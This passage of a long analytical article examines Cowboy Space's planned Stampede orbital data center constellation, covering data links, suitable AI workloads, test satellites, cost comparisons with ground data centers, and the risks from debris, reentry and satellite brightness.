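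The number of telescopes the full system needs depends on its traffic. Ten million tokens (short pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, take only 0.3 gigabits a second. If 20,000 satellites average one gigabit a second each, 100 telescopes at TBIRD's rate could receive the total of 20,000 gigabits a second. With a quarter of the telescopes in reach and half of those under cloud, the network would need about 800. Building them would be a large project, but the network could grow along with the constellation.

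### Work for an isolated megawatt

Inference suits these satellites best. A rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up half a terabyte at four bits per parameter. One rack can hold the whole model, with room for many users' conversations, so it doesn't need to exchange anything with other satellites. If radiation spoils an answer, the computer can produce it again. Laser links add little delay, since light covers even 10,000 kilometers in 33 milliseconds. Customers would notice a wait for a clear path to the ground more than this delay.

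With only one satellite in orbit, batch work is the more realistic business. A customer could upload a million documents to translate or summarize and collect the results hours later.

Data centers in orbit are well placed to process data from other satellites. An Earth-observation satellite can collect images faster than it can send them down, and a computer in orbit could reduce them to a short message about a fire or a ship. TechSpot considers this a more concrete use than adding general capacity. New Space Economy expects early demand from such work and from military customers who value resilience more than a low price. These users might fill a few satellites, but probably not all 20,000 in Stampede. Planet, which photographs nearly all the Earth's land every day, gathers about 30 terabytes a day, or 2.8 gigabits a second on average. A single laser link could carry more than 30 times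 that.

Training a large model across several satellites is much harder, because the chips have to exchange intermediate results all the time.

| Connection | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| One Starlink laser | 100 |
| TBIRD, satellite to ground | 200 |
| Google's bench test, each way | 800 |
| All links between the GPUs in one Vera Rubin rack | 2,080,000 |

Suppose ten satellites each hold a copy of a model and train it on different text. After every step, they have to average the corrections they have calculated for all the parameters. With an efficient method of exchange, this takes

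t = 2 · (n − 1)/n · S/B

where n is the number of satellites, S the size of the corrections and B the speed of the link. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, S is two terabytes, and the exchange takes 288 seconds over a Starlink-class laser. At 800 gigabits a second it takes 36. The calculation itself is much shorter. If a step covers 60 million tokens, five racks working at 40 percent of their top speed finish their share in about seven seconds. The GPUs would spend nearly all their time waiting.

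Faster links would help, and Google proposes to get them by flying satellites close together. Once a laser beam has spread wider than the receiving telescope, the light received falls with the square of the distance. Google's paper therefore describes a cluster of 81 satellites within a kilometer of its center, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Cowboy Space cannot copy this layout because a Stampede satellite is 132 meters long.

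Less frequent exchange looks more promising. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which eight groups of chips trained a small language model about as well as usual while exchanging data 500 times less often. In the example above, the satellites would compute for an hour between exchanges of under five minutes, which is tolerable. It is less clear how well this works for the largest models. Errors would also remain a problem. On the rough estimate above, radiation would disturb a GPU somewhere in a group of ten satellites every five minutes. By comparison, Meta had an unexpected interruption about every three hours while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs on the ground.

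Even with slow links between satellites, customers could adapt an existing model or train a smaller one on a single satellite's 360 GPUs.

### Reason-1 and Reason-2

Reason-1, Cowboy Space's power-beaming satellite, went into orbit on October 1, 2026, on SpaceX's shared Transporter-18 flight. Late that month, Yaffe told Woodburn that tests of the satellite's health had so far turned up "zero red flags" and that the first attempt to beam power to Earth would probably come within a few weeks. The company does not appear to have announced a beaming result by early December.

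In its June slides, the company describes the mission as, to its knowledge, the first demonstration of power beaming from space to the ground. The description needs a qualifier such as "by laser," because in 2023, on a campus roof, Caltech researchers detected a tiny amount of microwave power from their own satellite.

A successful power beam from Reason-1 would show that the company can build a powerful laser for space and keep it pointed at a spot on the ground. Stampede's data links need the same pointing ability, but they also have to switch the light billions of times a second and read the signal after it has passed through turbulent air. A power beam doesn't test either of these. Reason-1 also wouldn't show whether the company can run GPUs in orbit or remove a megawatt of heat.

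Reason-2 is closer to the data center business. It will run GPUs for commercial and government customers, including NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, which is working on processing weather data in orbit. The earlier goal was to launch in the first half of 2027, but Woodburn's October article gives only the year. Reason-2 appears to be the mission that SpaceNews described in May under the name Galactic Brain.

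Even a small satellite can measure the rate of bit flips well. If it carries two Rubin GPUs and runs them a third of the time for a year, the error rate estimated from Google's results implies about 19 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a quarter. The satellite would reveal little about permanent breakdowns, because both GPUs would probably survive the year whether the annual failure rate was 5 or 10 percent. Shared flights usually go to 500 or 600 kilometers, where Reason-2 would encounter fewer trapped protons than Stampede, so its error counts would need adjusting upward to apply to Stampede.

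The work for NOAA could show whether a customer finds processing in orbit useful, which a beam test on the ground cannot. But it uses only a few GPUs that run intermittently, so it doesn't test sharing results among five racks. A single small satellite also cannot test a laser link between two very large ones. Cowboy Space can test that link only when its second Stampede satellite is in orbit.

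## Cost compared with a data center on the ground

Bhatt says Big Iron will lead to AI computing that costs less in orbit than on the ground. According to Nexithon Technologies, Cowboy Space expects the costs to be equal around 2031. Cowboy Space has not published the calculation behind that date. The disclosures in Yaffe's slides mention material costs and "illustrative cost and margin economics," but the rest of the slides contain neither, so the company probably has a cost model that it shows to investors.

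Outsiders can only estimate the costs from the prices of comparable things. The two estimates below cover one megawatt of computing hardware running around the clock for five years, the planned life of a Stampede satellite. They leave out interest and profit.

### One megawatt on the ground

Chips cost far more than anything else. Forethought budgets $25.6 million per megawatt for computing hardware. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt site contains about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment, or $35 million per megawatt.

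New Space Economy cites a JLL forecast of $11.3 million per megawatt for the building and its basic power and cooling equipment. This is a world average for 2026 and excludes land. *The $200/kg Threshold*, an essay on the economics of orbital data centers, gives a range of $10 million to $14 million. The low case spreads the building's cost over 20 years, as Forethought does, so a quarter of it counts toward five years of computing. The high case counts the full cost in the first five years, as a cautious investor might.

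| $ million per megawatt over five years | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 25.6 | 35.0 | Forethought, May 2026; Huang, August 2025 |
| Building and power equipment | 2.1 | 11.2 | *The $200/kg Threshold*, less cooling |
| Cooling equipment | 0.4 | 2.8 | 15–20% of the facility, Forethought, May 2026 |
| Electricity | 3.9 | 7.4 | 8 and 13 cents per kWh, US averages for industrial and commercial customers in 2024; the site draws 1.1 or 1.3 times the computers' power |
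| Grid connection | 0.1 | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Staff, repairs and taxes | 1.0 | 3.0 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **33.1** | **59.9** | |
| **Total without chips** | **7.5** | **24.9** | |

Electricity is about 12 percent of the total in both cases. Forethought's figure for a site on the grid is $37.6 million, or $12 million without chips, which is within this range.

### The same megawatt in orbit

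The cost of a Big Iron flight is the largest unknown. SpaceX last listed a Falcon 9 launch at $69.85 million, in May 2025, and Rocket Lab raised the price of its unflown Neutron to $70 million this November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026). A company that flies its own rocket pays only the cost of the flight, not the list price. Elon Musk said in 2020 that reflying a used Falcon 9 cost SpaceX about $15 million, including about $10 million for a new upper stage. For Big Iron, $15 million is an optimistic low estimate because the rocket is bigger and would have to be developed from scratch.

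| $ million per megawatt over five years | Low | High | Basis | What Cowboy Space has published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 25.6 | 35.0 | Same as on the ground | Type and number, no price |
| Rocket flight, with upper stage | 15.0 | 70.0 | Musk, 2020; Nexithon Technologies, November 2026 | Payload and thrust, no cost |
| Solar wings | 3.2 | 16.0 | Assumption: 1.6 MW of cells at $2 or $10 per watt | Outer dimensions, no price |
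| Radiators | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2% and 4.5% of total cost, Forethought, May 2026 | No size or price |
| Rest of the satellite | 4.1 | 10.0 | Low case matches the $8 million for all spacecraft systems in *The $200/kg Threshold*; high case is an assumption | No price |
| Ground stations | 0.1 | 1.0 | Assumption: 25 satellites share a $2 million telescope, or 5 share a $5 million one | No price |
| Operations | 0.5 | 3.0 | Assumption | No price |
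| Failed launches | 0.2 | 6.7 | Assumption: one flight in 200, or one in 20 | No estimate |
| Hardware idled by dead chips | 1.3 | 27.2 | Chip failures of 2% or 9% a year | No estimate |
| **Total** | **50.7** | **171.1** | | |
| **Total without chips** | **25.1** | **136.1** | | |

The row for dead chips accounts for the share of the solar wings, radiators and launch that goes to waste when a GPU fails in orbit. Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips, which is the share of GPUs that would be dead by the end of year five if 9 percent failed each year. But the average loss over the five years is only 20 percent, which a quarter more hardware would make up for. The dead chips themselves cost about the same in orbit and on the ground, because an operator on the ground has to buy replacements.

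A data center in orbit costs about 1.5 times as much as one on the ground if both low cases hold and 2.9 times as much if both high cases do. Excluding chips, the cheapest satellite in this estimate costs about the same as the most expensive building.

The cost of the rocket flight varies most between the two cases, by $55 million. The solar wings could cost more than the table shows, because both cases assume cheap silicon cells. The high-efficiency cells used on many spacecraft can cost $100 a watt or more once assembled into an array, and at $100 a watt the wings of one satellite would cost $160 million.

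### How much free sunlight can save

A satellite with free sunlight saves at most the ground operator's electricity bill, $3.9 million to $7.4 million over five years. It also saves the building, the cooling equipment and the grid connection. The most that Cowboy Space can spend on launching and building a satellite, not counting the chips, and still match the ground is

C = a · G − O

G is the ground cost that the satellite avoids, a is the average share of its chips that still work, and O is the cost of ground stations, operations and failed launches. The table assumes a 22.5-tonne satellite and uses the favorable values from the low case, 95 percent for a and $0.8 million for O.

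| Ground cost avoided | G ($ million) | Highest cost of launch and satellite ($ million) | Per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity only, low | 3.9 | 2.9 | $130 |
| Electricity only, high | 7.4 | 6.2 | $280 |
| Everything except chips, low | 7.5 | 6.3 | $280 |
| Everything except chips, Forethought's site on the grid | 12.0 | 10.6 | $470 |
| Everything except chips, high | 24.9 | 22.9 | $1,020 |

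In the low case for orbit, the flight and the satellite together cost $23 million, so they break even only against the most expensive ground site. To break even against Forethought's site with an $8 million satellite, the flight could cost at most $2.6 million, about a quarter of what Musk said a Falcon 9 upper stage costs. Even if Big Iron's upper stage replaced all of the satellite except the wings and radiators at no extra cost, the flight would have to cost less than $7 million.

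Turyshev sets a similar limit:

(L + B) · m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_terr

L and B are the costs per kilogram of launching and building the satellite, and m is its mass per kilowatt of computing. The other terms are the costs of communications, operations and equivalent infrastructure on the ground, all per kilowatt. Assuming 40 kilograms per kilowatt and a ground cost of $10,000 to $40,000, he finds that launch and construction together can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, before communications and operations. Stampede's planned 20 to 25 kilograms per kilowatt would raise that limit to between $400 and $2,000, but the limit for a whole satellite would stay at $10 million to $40 million because the satellite would weigh less. Each satellite also takes up a whole Big Iron rocket, whatever it weighs.

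### What other estimates count

Published estimates seem to disagree wildly, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Launch price at which orbit competes | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Suncatcher paper, November 2025 | About $200/kg | Launch alone with electricity |
| Turyshev, May 2026 | $250–1,000/kg, including construction of the satellite | Satellite and launch with ground infrastructure |
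| Forethought, May 2026 | About $100/kg | All costs, including chips |
| Philip Johnston of Starcloud, in McKinsey's interview | About $500/kg | No breakdown |
| *The $200/kg Threshold* | Below $200/kg | Satellite and launch with the building |

Google expects launch prices to reach $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s if they keep falling as they have. At that price, launching a Stampede satellite would cost $4 million to $5 million, about as much as five years of electricity. But Google's comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite. *The $200/kg Threshold* adds $8 million for construction, which brings the cost in orbit to $16.28 million per megawatt, compared with $10 million to $14 million on the ground, both excluding chips.

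Leaving out the chips also makes orbit look more expensive relative to the ground. *Orbital AI Data Centers Face 18x Cost Reduction Challenge* (2026), a news summary, puts a gigawatt in orbit at $42.4 billion and one on the ground at $14 billion, a ratio of about 3. The ground figure must leave out the chips, which alone would cost more than $14 billion. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips to both figures lowers the ratio to 1.7. The consulting firm Bain finds that 100 megawatts would cost roughly 50 percent more per kilowatt in orbit today and thinks orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s. Another consulting firm, BCG, puts the cost in orbit today at 2.5 to 3 times the cost on the ground, falling to about 1.5 times over the next decade.

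The optimists' best case comes from Forethought, which estimates that five years of computing in orbit would cost $30.3 billion per gigawatt, 19 percent less than on the grid, if launches cost $50 per kilogram and hardware were 54 percent lighter than on the ground. At $250 per kilogram and without the lighter hardware, it would cost 28 percent more. Musk has gone further, saying that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two or three years. In its January application to the FCC, SpaceX also expected very low operating costs, but the savings from these can't exceed what a data center on the ground spends on operations.

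Starcloud's 2024 white paper estimated that a 40-megawatt cluster would cost $8.2 million over ten years in orbit and $167 million on the ground, not counting chips. The orbital figure includes only $2 million for the solar array, or five cents a watt, which is less than the price of ordinary panels used on the ground. Forethought also found Starcloud's estimates too optimistic.

Forethought's figures also give reasons to doubt Cowboy Space. In its model, launching on a Starship that flies once costs about $475 per kilogram. Reusing only the booster lowers that to $228, and flying both stages ten times lowers it to $93, close to the price at which data centers in orbit become competitive. Most of the drop from $228 to $93 comes from reusing the upper stage, which Big Iron's design rules out. At $100 per kilogram, a rival could launch 22.5 tonnes for $2.25 million, while Cowboy Space would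 pay $15 million in the low case above. However, SpaceX has not published a Starship price for outside customers and may charge them much more than its own cost.

### What an earlier start is worth

A customer who cannot get power on the ground might pay extra to start sooner. OpenAI's contract with Oracle can be used to estimate how much. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the contract was worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or $13.3 million per megawatt each year. Subtracting Forethought's cost on the grid, $37.6 million per megawatt over five years, leaves a profit of $5.8 million per megawatt each year. A delay costs the operator this profit rather than the full revenue, because the operator can put off buying the chips.

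In the low case, orbit costs $13.1 million more than Forethought's site on the grid, so it would have to start a little over two years earlier to make up the difference. Cowboy Space says grid queues in some markets last five to seven years, as Nexithon Technologies reports. A developer who joined one in mid-2026 would get power between mid-2031 and mid-2033. If the first Stampede satellite begins operating at the end of 2028, it will have a head start of two and a half to four and a half years. That head start would be worth $14 million to $26 million, enough to cover the extra cost.

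This works only if Big Iron flies on time and an early flight costs about as much as a routine Falcon 9 flight. SpaceX had been flying Falcon 9 for ten years when Musk gave the $15 million figure. If Big Iron is three to five years late, as the comparable rockets that have flown were, the developer in the queue will have power at about the same time.

A data center on the ground can also avoid the wait for the grid by generating its own power. Forethought estimates that a site with solar panels and gas generators costs $36.8 million per megawatt over five years, slightly less than one on the grid. xAI, Musk's AI company, brought its first Memphis site online in 122 days, partly with gas turbines on site. Gas turbines have waiting lists too, but a site that runs entirely on solar panels and batteries would cost $42.5 million per megawatt. That is $4.9 million more than a site on the grid,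 and a customer who can build a solar site has little reason to pay a larger premium to skip the queue. Using the solar site's cost in the formula above raises the limit for a launch and satellite to $15 million, still well short of the low case's $23 million.

Land and local consent are harder to replace. By mid-2025, local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects, according to an industry tracker cited by Forethought. If opposition spreads, even a site with its own power may not get built, and the case for orbit will improve. But a rocket company also needs permits, especially to launch several times a day.

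### A trillion dollars and 20 gigawatts

At the low-case prices, each Stampede satellite would cost $48.7 million, counting its chips, flight and share of ground stations. A constellation of 20,000 would cost about $970 billion, or $2.7 trillion in the high case. Replacing 4,000 satellites a year would add $195 billion annually in the low case. Customers could reduce the company's bill by supplying their own chips, which make up just over half of the low-case cost of each satellite.

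Cowboy Space has raised $365 million, less than 0.04% of the low total. That would pay for seven satellites if the rocket already existed. It might cover much of the rocket's development if the company is as frugal as SpaceX, which spent about $300 million (well over $400 million in today's money) developing the first Falcon 9. AST SpaceMobile's $1.3 billion engine deal suggests a higher price now. Either way, Cowboy Space would need more money for a launch site, factories and the satellites.

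Stampede's computers would draw 20 gigawatts, which comes to 175 terawatt-hours over a full year, or slightly less because of eclipses. The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, as Enlit World reported in April 2026 from International Energy Agency figures. Stampede's computers would use 36 percent of that, or 40 to 47 percent counting the cooling and other overhead that the same computers would need on the ground. Turyshev cites an estimate that all US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, almost exactly what the full system would use in a year.

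A hundred launches a year could sustain 500 satellites. These would cost about $24 billion in the low case and use 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.9 percent of the electricity used by the world's data centers in 2025. A company could conceivably raise that much money, but the satellites would do little to relieve the power shortage.

### Who has agreed to buy

Cowboy Space has not named a customer that has agreed to buy computing on a Stampede satellite. The partners in Yaffe's slides are Nvidia, as a chip supplier; Lockheed, for beaming power on the Moon; and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, for solar cell research. The agreements with Lockheed and the laboratory do not involve renting GPUs. NOAA's weather work on Reason-2 is closer to a sale of computing, but Reason-2 is a small test satellite.

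Yaffe has said that government customers want to see a finished rocket first. Yet Rocket Lab signed about $515 million of Neutron contracts between July and September, before the rocket had flown, and has sold out Neutron's first sixteen flights, according to Nexithon Technologies. Unlike Cowboy Space, though, Rocket Lab has been launching a smaller rocket for years.

Some buyers may accept a higher price because they need something other than cheap computing. BCG gives the example of data that by law must not cross national borders, and estimates that such uses could give satellites 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI data center market by 2040. Cowboy Space could serve these customers without matching the cost of a data center on the ground.

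At today's prices, however, the company could earn more by selling its launches. At the rate in the OpenAI contract, a one-megawatt satellite at 95 percent of its capacity would bring in about $63 million over five years. After paying for the chips, the satellite and its operation, the company would have roughly $29 million left for the launch. Rocket Lab charges $70 million to launch about 13 tonnes to low orbit, and Big Iron is supposed to carry more, to an orbit that is harder to reach. Unless launch prices fall a lot before Big Iron is ready, Cowboy Space will earn less from each flight it uses for its own data centers than it would from selling that flight.

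## Collisions, disposal and the night sky

Cowboy Space wants orbits of 700 to 1,000 kilometers for their sunlight, but these are also among the orbits with the most debris. In 2007 China destroyed its old weather satellite Fengyun-1C with a missile at about 865 kilometers, leaving more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. Two years later a working satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a dead Russian one at 790 kilometers, adding about 2,000 more. About 20 empty Zenit rocket stages, nine tonnes each, orbit near 840 kilometers. The four sample satellites on Cowboy Space's form would fly in the middle of this debris, at 830 to 860 kilometers.

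When the FCC (2020) rewrote its debris rules, it noted that some analysts think parts of low orbit are close to a "runaway" state or already in it. In that state, collisions between pieces of debris make new pieces faster than the atmosphere removes them, so the total grows even if nobody launches anything else. Cowboy Space wants to use the altitudes where studies usually locate this risk.

### How long a dead satellite stays up

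At these heights, only a trace of air slows a satellite down. On a circular orbit, it loses altitude at the rate

da/dt = −(C · A/m) · ρ · √(μ · a)

where a is the distance from the Earth's center, A the area the satellite presents to the air, m its mass, ρ the density of the air and μ the Earth's gravitational constant. C, the drag coefficient, is about 2.2. The air thins so quickly with height that a few hundred kilometers make the difference between years and centuries.

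The estimates below use the average atmospheric density over a solar cycle and assume a Stampede satellite of 22.5 tonnes with 5,000 square meters of wings. A tumbling flat panel presents half its area to the airflow on average.

| Starting altitude | Ordinary satellite (0.01 m² per kg) | Stampede, tumbling with wings open | Stampede, wings never opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 km | 12 years | 1 year | 27 years |
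| 700 km | 50 years | 5 years | 120 years |
| 850 km | 330 years | 30 years | 750 years |
| 1,000 km | 1,200 years | 110 years | 2,700 years |

The real times could be several times longer or shorter, because the upper atmosphere swells when the Sun is active. The short times depend most on when in the 11-year solar cycle the satellite fails.

A dead satellite with open wings falls out of orbit about ten times faster than an ordinary one, but it has ten times the area, so it also sweeps through ten times as much space each year. Its chance of a collision over the whole descent is therefore about the same as that of a smaller satellite that falls more slowly. The wings cause little drag on a working satellite because, in this orbit, wings that face the Sun move edge-on through the air. The last column describes a likely early failure, in which a stage reaches orbit but never unfolds.

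The FCC decided in 2022 that leaving satellites to come down over decades was "no longer sustainable" and cut the time allowed for disposal after a mission ends from 25 years to five. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) put the new limit into effect. Above about 700 kilometers, drag alone won't bring a Stampede satellite down in time, even with its wings open, so the satellite has to use its engines.

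Lowering one side of the orbit to 50 kilometers, low enough to control where the satellite reenters, takes a speed change of 180 to 260 meters per second. At an exhaust speed of 2.5 kilometers per second, this requires 1.7 to 2.4 tonnes of propellant, which the earlier 22.5-tonne estimate for the light version of the satellite does not include.

SpaceX, by contrast, is lowering about 4,400 Starlink satellites to around 480 kilometers to reduce the risk of debris, as Robert Wall reports in *SpaceX Plans Starlink Orbital Changes*. A dead satellite at that altitude falls out of orbit within a few years without any help. Cowboy Space cannot easily do the same, because satellites in lower orbits spend more time in the Earth's shadow.

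### Small probabilities times 20,000

The FCC's debris limits apply to each satellite separately. In its checklist for small satellites, for example, the agency asks whether the chance that small debris will prevent disposal is 0.01 or less "for an individual space station" (FCC, 2024). Cowboy Space accepts this limit. According to New Space Economy, the company also promises in its Technical Annex that the probability of hitting a large object before reentry will be below 0.001. The FCC requires a disposal success rate of at least 90 percent and sets a goal of 99 percent for large constellations.

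| Limit or goal for one satellite | Result for 20,000 satellites exactly at the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 chance that small debris prevents disposal | 200 stranded satellites |
| 0.001 chance of hitting a large object | 20 collisions |
| 99% chance of successful disposal | 200 dead satellites |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of a casualty on the ground | 2 casualties |

These totals are for one generation of satellites, and Cowboy Space would launch a new generation every five years. The two groups of 200 may largely be the same satellites, since debris can cause disposal to fail. At 20 to 25 tonnes each, 200 satellites would weigh 4,000 to 5,000 tonnes. Everything now in Earth orbit, working or dead, weighs roughly 15,000 tonnes. The complete constellation would weigh about 450,000 tonnes.

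The table shows the worst results the rules allow, not a forecast. A careful operator can do much better, but one that only met the 90 percent minimum for disposal would leave 2,000 dead satellites per generation.

The limit on large collisions also comes with an important allowance. An operator may count the probability as zero for as long as the satellite can maneuver effectively, and the annex relies on this. Stampede would need it. The expected number of collisions for a satellite that cannot dodge is

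N = n · v · A · t

where n is the number of objects per unit of volume, v their average speed relative to the satellite, A its exposed area and t the time. Around 850 kilometers there is about one object of 10 centimeters or more in every 20 million cubic kilometers, and a typical relative speed is 10 kilometers a second. With 2,500 square meters exposed, N comes to about 0.04 a year, or 0.2 over five years. That is 200 times the limit. Most of these objects would go through a wing, which might tear it without destroying the satellite. But the body alone, with an exposed area of about 100 square meters, would still exceed the limit eightfold.

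### What dodging can do

A satellite needs little propellant to avoid a collision if the warning comes early. Changing its speed along the orbit shifts its later position by about three times the speed change multiplied by the elapsed time, so a change of one centimeter per second, made half a day ahead, moves it 1.3 kilometers. That is ten times the satellite's length, and a 22.5-tonne satellite can do it with a tenth of a kilogram of propellant.

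Traffic is the harder problem, because Stampede would send about eleven satellites up and eleven down every day, nearly all of them through the altitudes that Starlink uses. Each would be 132 meters long with its wings open. SpaceX's collision avoidance report to the FCC lists 1,809 maneuvers for a single Chinese satellite, apparently the number of times Starlink satellites moved out of its way. SpaceX also coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the reporting period.

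Satellites that can no longer maneuver are the larger danger. If one percent of each generation failed at 850 kilometers and took 30 years to come down, the formula above gives nine or ten collisions between the bodies of those 200 satellites and large objects during the descent. Failures would average 40 a year, so about 1,200 dead satellites would eventually be drifting down at any time. The estimate assumes that debris density stays at today's level, but it would rise if bodies of this mass began to break up.

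Satellites cannot dodge debris that is too small to track. The European Space Agency estimates that there are about 2,600 pieces between a millimeter and a centimeter in size for every object of 10 centimeters or more. If that ratio holds at 850 kilometers, these pieces would hit a Stampede satellite's wings around a hundred times a year and its body about four times. The satellite would stay within the 0.01 limit only if no more than one in 2,000 hits on its body disabled the equipment needed for disposal.

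The ratio may be wrong, however. NASA describes a "critical data gap" for millimeter-sized debris above 600 kilometers and has been working since 2002 on sensors to fill it. Until a sensor flies there, neither Cowboy Space nor the FCC can calculate this risk with much confidence.

Satellites can also break up without hitting anything. Accidental explosions account for 214 of the 282 breakups counted in NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025). Propellant left in the tanks of old rocket stages has caused many of these explosions, and every Stampede satellite is a rocket stage. Cowboy Space says its tanks and batteries will have failsafe mechanisms and that it will remove all stored energy at the end of a satellite's life. It also says it will carry no liquids that persist as droplets, which is a reasonable claim for ammonia because it evaporates in a vacuum. By contrast, Soviet radar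 satellites leaked liquid-metal coolant at about 900 kilometers, and some of those droplets are still there.

### The objections

Yaffe's June slides give the company's general position on safety in one line, describing Stampede as "designed to comply with FCC rules and best practices." The Secure World Foundation considers this sort of statement inadequate. In its July comments, it quotes the company's promise in the application that it "will design its satellites to comply with the Commission's rules for post ..." and replies that committing to comply in future is different from showing that the company has assessed the risks.

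The annex's figures of 0.01 and 0.001 are FCC thresholds, not results calculated for a Stampede satellite. To calculate those results, the company needs the satellite's area, mass, shielding and propulsion, which are not final. It could still publish a range now, as the estimates above do, and show how the result changes with size and altitude.

The foundation's strongest objection is that limits for single satellites do not suit a system this large. It lists nearly the same figures as the table above and argues that small risks "compound quickly" across tens of thousands of satellites. In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on whether to judge collision risk for each satellite or for a whole system, and it later returned to the question, according to *FCC's Space Bureau Seeks to Refresh the Record on Orbital Debris Mitigation*. To keep the expected number of large collisions below one for all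 of Stampede, each satellite's collision probability would have to stay under 0.00005, a twentieth of the present limit.

Cowboy Space's lack of experience with constellations matters more for collisions than for the radio license, because the calculated collision risk of zero assumes that the operator reliably steers its satellites out of the way. The company had not flown a satellite when the foundation wrote its comments, but it now has one. The foundation adds that TraCSS, the US government's new traffic service for satellites, is not yet fully operational.

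The Center for Space Environmentalism (CSE), which astronomer John Barentine co-founded in 2025, has filed comments on Stampede and criticized data centers in orbit more broadly. In comments on four other satellite plans, quoted in Inside Climate News' *A Commercial Space Race Prompts a Thorny Question*, it warned of "a massive industrialization of orbit that poses severe collision risks." SpaceX called such concerns "baseless fearmongering." In its reply, the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) argues that automatic maneuvering does not solve the crowding when operators stack shells of satellites.

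The satellites would physically fit. If Cowboy Space divided its 300-kilometer range of altitudes into 60 layers, each would hold about 330 satellites, spaced 136 kilometers apart in a single ring. Satellites that stay in position pose little danger to each other. The center's point about stacking applies to satellites that are changing altitude or have stopped working, since both pass through the layers below.

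### Starmind in the same orbits

Cowboy Space chose its altitude range partly to avoid other large constellations, but SpaceX now has a license that covers the same altitudes. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) describes six authorized shells between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, a span that includes all of Stampede's range. SpaceX cannot yet use much of the shared range. The FCC accepted its debris plan only below 600 kilometers, so four of the six shells need further approval (GeekRadar, *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit*, 2026). SpaceX plans to put nearly all its satellites in those four shells.

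SpaceX has proposed to dispose of satellites by reentry or by moving them to higher orbits or orbits around the Sun. The FCC postponed its decision on moving them to other orbits. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that Starmind's satellites will also be large, at 70 to 75 meters.

A satellite's direction of travel could affect collision risk as much as its altitude does. Satellites that cross the equator northward at the same time of day move in the same direction, often at low speed relative to one another. If one operator chooses a 6 a.m. crossing and another chooses 6 p.m., their satellites meet almost head-on at nearly 15 kilometers a second. Companies could avoid most of this danger by agreeing on one direction, but then all their satellites would have their eclipses in the same season.

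### Ninety thousand tonnes a year

At full size, Stampede would bring down 4,000 satellites a year, or about one every two hours. Together they would weigh 80,000 to 100,000 tonnes. Dust and rocks from space add very roughly 15,000 tonnes a year to the atmosphere, although published estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

Large rocket stages do not burn up completely during reentry. Between 2020 and 2022, four Chinese Long March 5B stages of about 20 tonnes each fell uncontrolled, and pieces of one landed in villages in Ivory Coast. A Stampede satellite would have a similar mass and a body of stainless steel, which survives reentry better than aluminum because it melts at a much higher temperature.

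The expected number of casualties is the area in which falling pieces could hit someone, multiplied by the population density. If twenty pieces of one square meter each reach the ground, the dangerous area is about 50 square meters, including a margin for the width of a person. Population density beneath a polar orbit averages about 12 people per square kilometer. This gives 0.0006 expected casualties per satellite, six times the limit of 1 in 10,000. On these assumptions, Cowboy Space would have to aim its satellites at an empty stretch of ocean.

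With aimed re-entries, only the failed satellites would come down at random. For 200 of them, the expected number of casualties is 0.12 per generation, far below the two that the limit would allow. Aiming requires a strong final push, which the stage's rocket engine might provide if it can restart after five years in space. But an engine as powerful as one Clydesdale would accelerate a 22.5-tonne satellite at about six times the Earth's gravity. The wings would break off and could stay in orbit as debris, so the company would need to fold them first or use much smaller thrusters.

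The part that burns turns into metal vapor and then into fine particles that sink slowly through the stratosphere. In 2023, Daniel Murphy and colleagues reported from aircraft measurements that about 10 percent of the larger sulfuric acid particles there contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft. The comparison below assumes that each satellite contains 5 to 10 tonnes of stainless steel and 2 tonnes of aluminum, that all of it vaporizes, and that the natural input has the composition of primitive meteorites.

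| Material | Natural input per year | Stampede per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15,000 t | 80,000–100,000 t | 5–7 |
| Iron | 2,800 t | 14,000–28,000 t | 5–10 |
| Aluminum | 130 t | 8,000 t | about 60 |
| Chromium | 40 t | 3,600–7,200 t | 90–180 |

The true amounts would be lower, especially for steel, because much of it would reach the surface. A satellite that burns up completely poses no danger to people on the ground but leaves more metal in the air.

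Researchers know much less about the effects of reentry than about the quantities of material involved. The Secure World Foundation describes the effects of mass reentry as "not yet fully understood." Aluminum oxide particles can help chlorine destroy ozone, and metal particles might change how the stratosphere absorbs and reflects heat. The effects would also depend on how large Stampede becomes. At 100 launches a year, reentries would add about 2,250 tonnes a year, equal to 15 percent of the natural input, though chromium could still exceed its natural level.

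### Bright wings at dusk

Astronomers object to these constellations because satellites stay in sunlight after the ground below is dark. A satellite at 850 kilometers that passes overhead remains lit until the Sun is 28 degrees below the horizon, while astronomical darkness begins at 18 degrees. A dawn-dusk orbit keeps the whole constellation near the line between day and night, so it crowds the sky after sunset and before sunrise, when astronomers search for asteroids that come from the direction of the Sun.

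How much Stampede would interfere depends strongly on season and place. At the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, at 30 degrees south, satellites that cross the equator northward at 6 p.m. would pass overhead in June when the Sun is about 16 degrees below the horizon and the sky is almost fully dark. Many would stay high in the sky for most of an hour. In December, the ring they form would pass overhead before sunset and would have nearly set by the time the sky was dark.

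If all 20,000 satellites shared one ring, about three would pass any point on it every second. A 30-second telescope exposure of the ring could record nearly a hundred streaks. Spreading the satellites over several planes would put fewer streaks in each image but affect more of the sky. Observers could also point away from the ring and lose only part of the sky for part of the night.

The brightness of a large flat wing, compared with the Sun, is roughly

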